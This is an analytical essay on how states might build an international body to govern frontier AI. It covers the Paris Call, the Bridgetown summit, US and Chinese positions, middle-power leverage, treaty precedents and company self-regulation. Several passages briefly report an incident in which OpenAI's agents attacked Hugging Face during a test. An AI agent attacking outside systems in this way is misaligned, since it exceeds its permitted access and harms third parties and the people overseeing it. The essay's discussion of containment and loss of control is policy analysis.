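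France had not signed the September call, but its president, Emmanuel Macron, organised his own appeal on 9 November. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the September call among the efforts it builds on, which may explain why some later reports count France as a supporter. Policymakers, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that developers also promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models, and that non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties. France is still only bringing parties together, although a verifying body would need a shared method of evaluation.

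The third appeal came from Barbados, which held a summit on AI safety with the UN in Bridgetown on 23 November. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reported that António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by independent oversight. The organisers wanted common principles that each country could adapt to its own system, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, and were not trying to write a treaty. A UN official told the meeting that rich countries have about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents and low-income countries have six.

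Many of the governments in Bridgetown wanted to use AI as well as restrain it. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that participants proposed regional pools of processors that would give every country a basic amount of computing power. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that each country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. An authority that offered these governments only inspections would probably lose much of their support.

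Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in September, up from three in 2017. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and the framework he asked for will depend on a successor who may have other priorities.

### What Washington rejects and what it accepts

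Donald Trump rejected such proposals at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," he said of superintelligence, his administration's preferred word for AI, and added that the United States would not allow it. In the same speech, quoted in News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026), he called the technology "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed very careful management. Trump has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold America back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026).

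The US government has already opposed a much weaker body, the UN's scientific panel on AI, which cannot order anyone to do anything. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Washington's objection therefore concerns who shapes the discussion of AI as well as who makes the rules, and a promise to keep a new UN body weak would probably not win its support.

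The administration does accept arrangements that it controls. In late September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord promising internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement, so it doesn't amount to even the weakest of the four kinds of international body. But if foreign governments ask for outside testing, American officials can point to the accord and say that the companies are already supervised at home.

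Washington also cooperates with selected partners through Pax Silica, a US-led group that works to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI needs. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reported that on 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The partners were Britain, Japan, India, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Pax Silica is a convening body with a narrow membership. Among nuclear institutions, it most resembles the Nuclear Suppliers Group, because its members could one day agree to withhold chips from a country that refused inspections. At present it protects its members' lead without limiting what they build.

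Three of those nine, Australia, Singapore and the Emirates, had signed the September call. Norway, which helped to launch it, has joined Pax Silica too, and Digital Watch's *Norway joins Pax Silica initiative to secure AI and semiconductor supply chains* reports that its officials hoped for better market access for Norwegian companies. These governments can consistently want both safer AI and a secure supply of it, but they would have to risk that supply to put pressure on Washington over safety.

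The G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December is unlikely to change the American position. The United States holds the presidency and has been narrowing the agenda, which it considers too broad, according to myportal.gr's *Δεν προσκαλούν τους επικεφαλής του ΔΝΤ και της Παγκόσμιας Τράπεζας στη G20*. Britain holds the presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to broker a global AI agreement. The British summit is due in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, almost exactly when Guterres's year ends. If leading systems keep improving at the pace the UN panel cited, the length of the software tasks they can complete will have doubled about two or three times by then.

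### What Beijing proposes

China's government supports international governance of AI in principle and wants a large role in designing it. In October 2023 Xi Jinping presented a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for equal rights to develop AI, a greater voice for developing countries and discussion within the UN. It also opposed exclusive groups and the use of technological advantages to hold other countries back. Fu Cong repeated this objection in the Security Council in September 2026.

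In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi promoted it at that year's APEC summit in South Korea, which Trump left before the leaders met. Xi said the organisation could set rules for governing AI and make the technology a public good for the international community, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr. Chinese officials suggested Shanghai as its headquarters.

Xi described a convening body that would also set some standards. He did not offer foreign inspectors access to Chinese laboratories or propose a limit on the largest training runs. Many developing countries would still find the plan attractive, since it promises them access to AI and treats them as participants. China would gain customers for its models and influence over standards, while giving up very little.

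The proposal also makes it harder for other governments to start an authority without the leaders. If they build an institution in Geneva or New York while China gathers members in Shanghai, a poorer country could join whichever offers more computing power and less scrutiny. Both organisations would therefore have a reason to keep their safety rules light. China was absent from the September call, but it accepted the UN's scientific panel and says it wants the UN to lead. It might join a UN institution that it had helped to design, particularly if the rules treated American and Chinese companies alike.

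### What the two have agreed

Senior American and Chinese officials met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety. After Trump and Xi met later that week, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The arrangement brings together only these two governments and has no power over either.

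It could still be useful after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, when a foreign victim would need to know quickly whether a government was responsible. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled. In 1972 they agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing one another at sea. Their navies met every year to review complaints, and dangerous encounters became less common even though no third party supervised the agreement.

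A channel helps only if both governments use it, and Beijing has cut communications before to show displeasure over other matters. It cancelled several military talks with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and did not agree to resume them until November 2023. The two governments would most need to talk if an AI incident occurred during a crisis over Taiwan, but Beijing would also be most tempted to cut communications then.

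The United States and China have found a little common ground on weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government promised inspections, and it is hard to see how an inspector could confirm what software a commander would consult in a crisis. But each side has its own reasons to honor the commitment, since neither wants a faulty program to start a nuclear war. Their situation resembles the stag hunt more than the prisoner's dilemma, so a simple statement may have some value even without inspections.

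Other governments are uneasy about a bargain in which they would have no say. In Bridgetown, Guterres warned that the ability to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies, which he called "an extremely dangerous development", according to RTTNews' *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has a similar complaint, but a commercial one. He told leaders at the Group of Seven (G7) summit in June that democracies should make sure they produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026).

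### What leverage do middle powers have?

Middle powers here are countries with considerable economic or diplomatic weight but no frontier AI developer. The argument for them starting alone is that if everyone waits for the United States and China, no authority may exist when a serious accident changes minds in those two countries. A smaller group could agree on tests, train inspectors and practise sharing incident reports now. Companies that sell in the group's markets would have to cooperate, and once they had met its standards abroad, their home governments would lose less by joining.

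This argument is strongest on markets. Macron told the Bridgetown summit in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they can sell. The European Union already does something similar on its own. Its AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Most of the leading American developers signed a code of practice under the Act in 2025, although Meta refused.

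Suppose a developer makes a profit of 100 a year, 20 of it in the members' markets. If the members demand independent tests that cost it 3, it will comply, because refusing would cost it 20. If they demand that it halt training, and it expects that to cost 60, it will give up their markets instead. The threat of losing market access is therefore generally effective for moderate demands, but not for limits that might decide who wins the race.

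The members would also lose if the developer left. If their companies and citizens gained 30 a year from its models, shutting it out would hurt them more than it hurt the developer. Their threat would be believable only if they thought an untested model did them more than 30 of harm. Macron's conduct illustrates the difficulty. In June he was pleading with Trump to let France use Anthropic's newest models, and in November he was proposing to keep companies out of markets unless they accepted common principles. His answer in June was that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might switch it off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. That argument becomes stronger if buyers have alternatives, and France promised more money for its own AI industry.

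Controls on sales are also limited because some dangers arise before a company sells anything. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test. To prevent a similar attack, members would have to make access to their markets depend on how a developer secures its laboratories, and then send inspectors to check. A foreign government might tolerate the security requirement but forbid the inspections.

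Middle powers also control parts of the chip supply. The Netherlands, which signed the September call, is home to ASML, and German firms make the mirrors and lasers in its best chipmaking machines. Together the two countries could slow the production of advanced chips everywhere. Most signatories have less power than this, but using it against the United States would seriously harm their own interests. ASML's machines contain American parts, its largest customers include American firms, and both countries rely on American protection against Russia. The threat is more plausible against a third country that refused inspections, and the United States might support it.

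Several signatories could offer expertise instead of threats. A coalition with good evaluators might find a flaw that a developer had missed, which both the developer and its government would want to know about. Japan's and Britain's AI security institutes already provide such expertise, and both countries' leaders offered it at the Paris meeting. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, added that states could supervise models in different ways. States can thus agree on how to measure a danger well before they agree on what to do about it.

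The UN panel is the part of this work that already has nearly universal membership behind it. It published its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the loss of human control, on the day of the September call. Guterres invited experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to work with it, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The panel could help define the capability thresholds at which states would meet. Without thresholds, governments would argue about whether a danger existed before they argued about how to respond. But the panel cannot demand evidence, so if a company knows that its newest model has crossed a threshold, the experts may find out only when the company chooses to tell them.

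### Would such a body govern anything?

Critics of a middle-power authority can point to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021. More than seventy states have joined, but none of the nine with nuclear weapons has, and the treaty has not eliminated any warheads. An AI authority without the United States and China could similarly have good rules but very little frontier AI development to apply them to.

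Supporters have a better precedent in the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Canada and Norway, both of which signed the September call, led the effort with campaign groups. They negotiated outside the UN's usual disarmament forum, where any state could block a decision. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but more than 160 states joined, legal trade in these mines almost stopped, and members destroyed tens of millions of them.

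The landmine treaty worked partly because its members had mines to give up. Most wars in which mines were used took place in countries that later joined, so the ban prevented many injuries even without the great powers. The comparison applies well to AI dangers that arise in many places, such as fraud or careless use in hospitals, but poorly to the danger of losing control of a frontier system, which for now would probably begin in an American or Chinese data centre.

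The landmine treaty also shows that members may leave an agreement when they feel threatened by a powerful state outside it. Finland, Estonia and Latvia left the treaty between December 2025 and January 2026 because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. All three signed the call for control of frontier AI less than a year later. Their support may be sincere, but they could decide about AI, as they did about landmines, that a rule is too dangerous to keep when a hostile neighbour ignores it.

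A body that begins without the leading states and companies therefore has to choose between two purposes. It could be a club that works around them, with strict rules and penalties for developers that break those rules. Or it could prepare an institution they might later join, in which case it should avoid settling questions that Washington and Beijing will insist on reopening. The club would have to show results quickly to keep its members, while the preparatory body could take longer but would be easier for companies and governments to ignore.

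The European Commission appears to want both a new international institution and its own rules. Its president signed the September call for such an institution. In October its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). If Europe's law were enough, Europe would have little need of a shared authority. Virkkunen may have meant only that Europe needs no further law of its own. But a government proud of its own rules will usually want international rules to copy them, and a coalition of middle powers could spend years arguing over whose rules to copy.

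The preparatory version seems more realistic. It fits what these governments have signed. It would require them to spend money and staff time, which they have some of, but not to confront the United States, which few of them would risk. Although it would not restrain the race, it would be useful even if the leaders never joined, because members would be better at testing the systems they buy.

### Do governments hold the power they would delegate?

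States can give an authority only the powers they have. In Bridgetown, Guterres argued that power once moved between countries but is now moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons". Private firms decide what to train, when to stop testing and whether to publish the weights. If those firms therefore hold the real power over frontier AI, a treaty among governments would be between the wrong parties.

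Washington's behaviour in 2026 suggests otherwise, at least for the United States. In June the Trump administration, citing national security, barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took them offline to comply, though it thought the government's concern did not justify the step. Macron welcomed American officials' recognition of the danger but called the directive a "strictly nationalist" reaction. G7 governments then began discussing a scheme to give "trusted partners" access. The US government alone had shut down a leading company's most advanced products within days, and its allies could only ask for an exception.

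A second case matters more for a verifying body. Until 11 October, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety testing. The institute belongs to a close ally, has considerable expertise, and had been working with developers, but it had no right to access the models. Any international inspectorate that relied on companies' goodwill could be interrupted in the same way, because the companies' own government can overrule them.

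China's government has at least as much power over its developers. Since 2023 it has required companies to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and to pass a security assessment, before offering them to the public. Both leading states can therefore stop a release. Both could also pass laws admitting foreign inspectors to private data centres, as members of the nuclear treaty do for privately owned reactors.

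Governments are much worse at knowing what to stop. A president can order a model offline, but his officials may learn what it can do mainly from the company that built it. In July, OpenAI itself traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. Governments can hire experts and demand records, and the British institute shows that a public body can become good at this, but few governments have done so. Most countries have neither the legal power over frontier companies nor the knowledge, so they have almost nothing to hand over to an authority.

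Many company leaders say they want governments to take charge. Sam Altman told the G7 in June not to cede its responsibilities to "AI labs like mine", and he asked for an international forum that would set standards for testing and analyse risks impartially. That would be a convening body with a role in setting standards, roughly what the September signatories also want. In September Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for slower development, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg favour continuing at speed, so the industry has no common position to bring to a negotiation.

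### Could companies govern themselves?

Some scholars would use the companies' knowledge rather than try to copy it inside governments. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to choose and pay one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and a government could withdraw the licence of any that let dangerous systems through. Several governments could license the same regulator, so it could work across borders without a new treaty.

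Shipping has used something like this since the eighteenth century. Private organisations called classification societies inspect ships and certify that they are sound, and insurers and governments rely on the certificates. The societies have the engineers that small maritime countries lack. But shipowners pay them and can switch to a more lenient society. In December 1999 the tanker Erika broke up off Brittany with a valid certificate from an Italian society, and French courts later held the society partly responsible for the pollution. Competition can lead private regulators to improve their methods or lower their standards, depending on whether a government is watching them.

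AI companies have already made joint promises without a treaty. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish safety frameworks and to stop developing a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. One of them was Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai, so American and Chinese developers accepted the same text before their governments had agreed on anything comparable. Companies have also signed the Paris Call. Seven took part on the day, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and by the Bridgetown summit Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

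Promises of this kind are weak because they carry no penalties. Each developer sets its own limits and judges whether it has met them, while its competitors are a few months behind or ahead. Companies cannot easily punish one another either. If American developers agreed among themselves to delay their next models, they might break competition law, which generally forbids rivals to restrict output together. They would need the US government's permission to delay jointly.

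About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, concluded in October that voluntary commitments were not enough. They asked for an international body that would set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents, which should eventually become public. Developers would at first have to isolate such systems from outside networks. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures rather than signs of an existential threat.

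A register of AI incidents would be worthwhile even if LeCun is right. Engineers in aviation and shipping report failures because most of them have ordinary causes. A register would also be one of the easiest things to start without the leading states. A company could report an accident to a body in Geneva or London without revealing its code, and researchers everywhere could learn from it. But the company could also leave out its worst accidents, and its government could order it to stop reporting.
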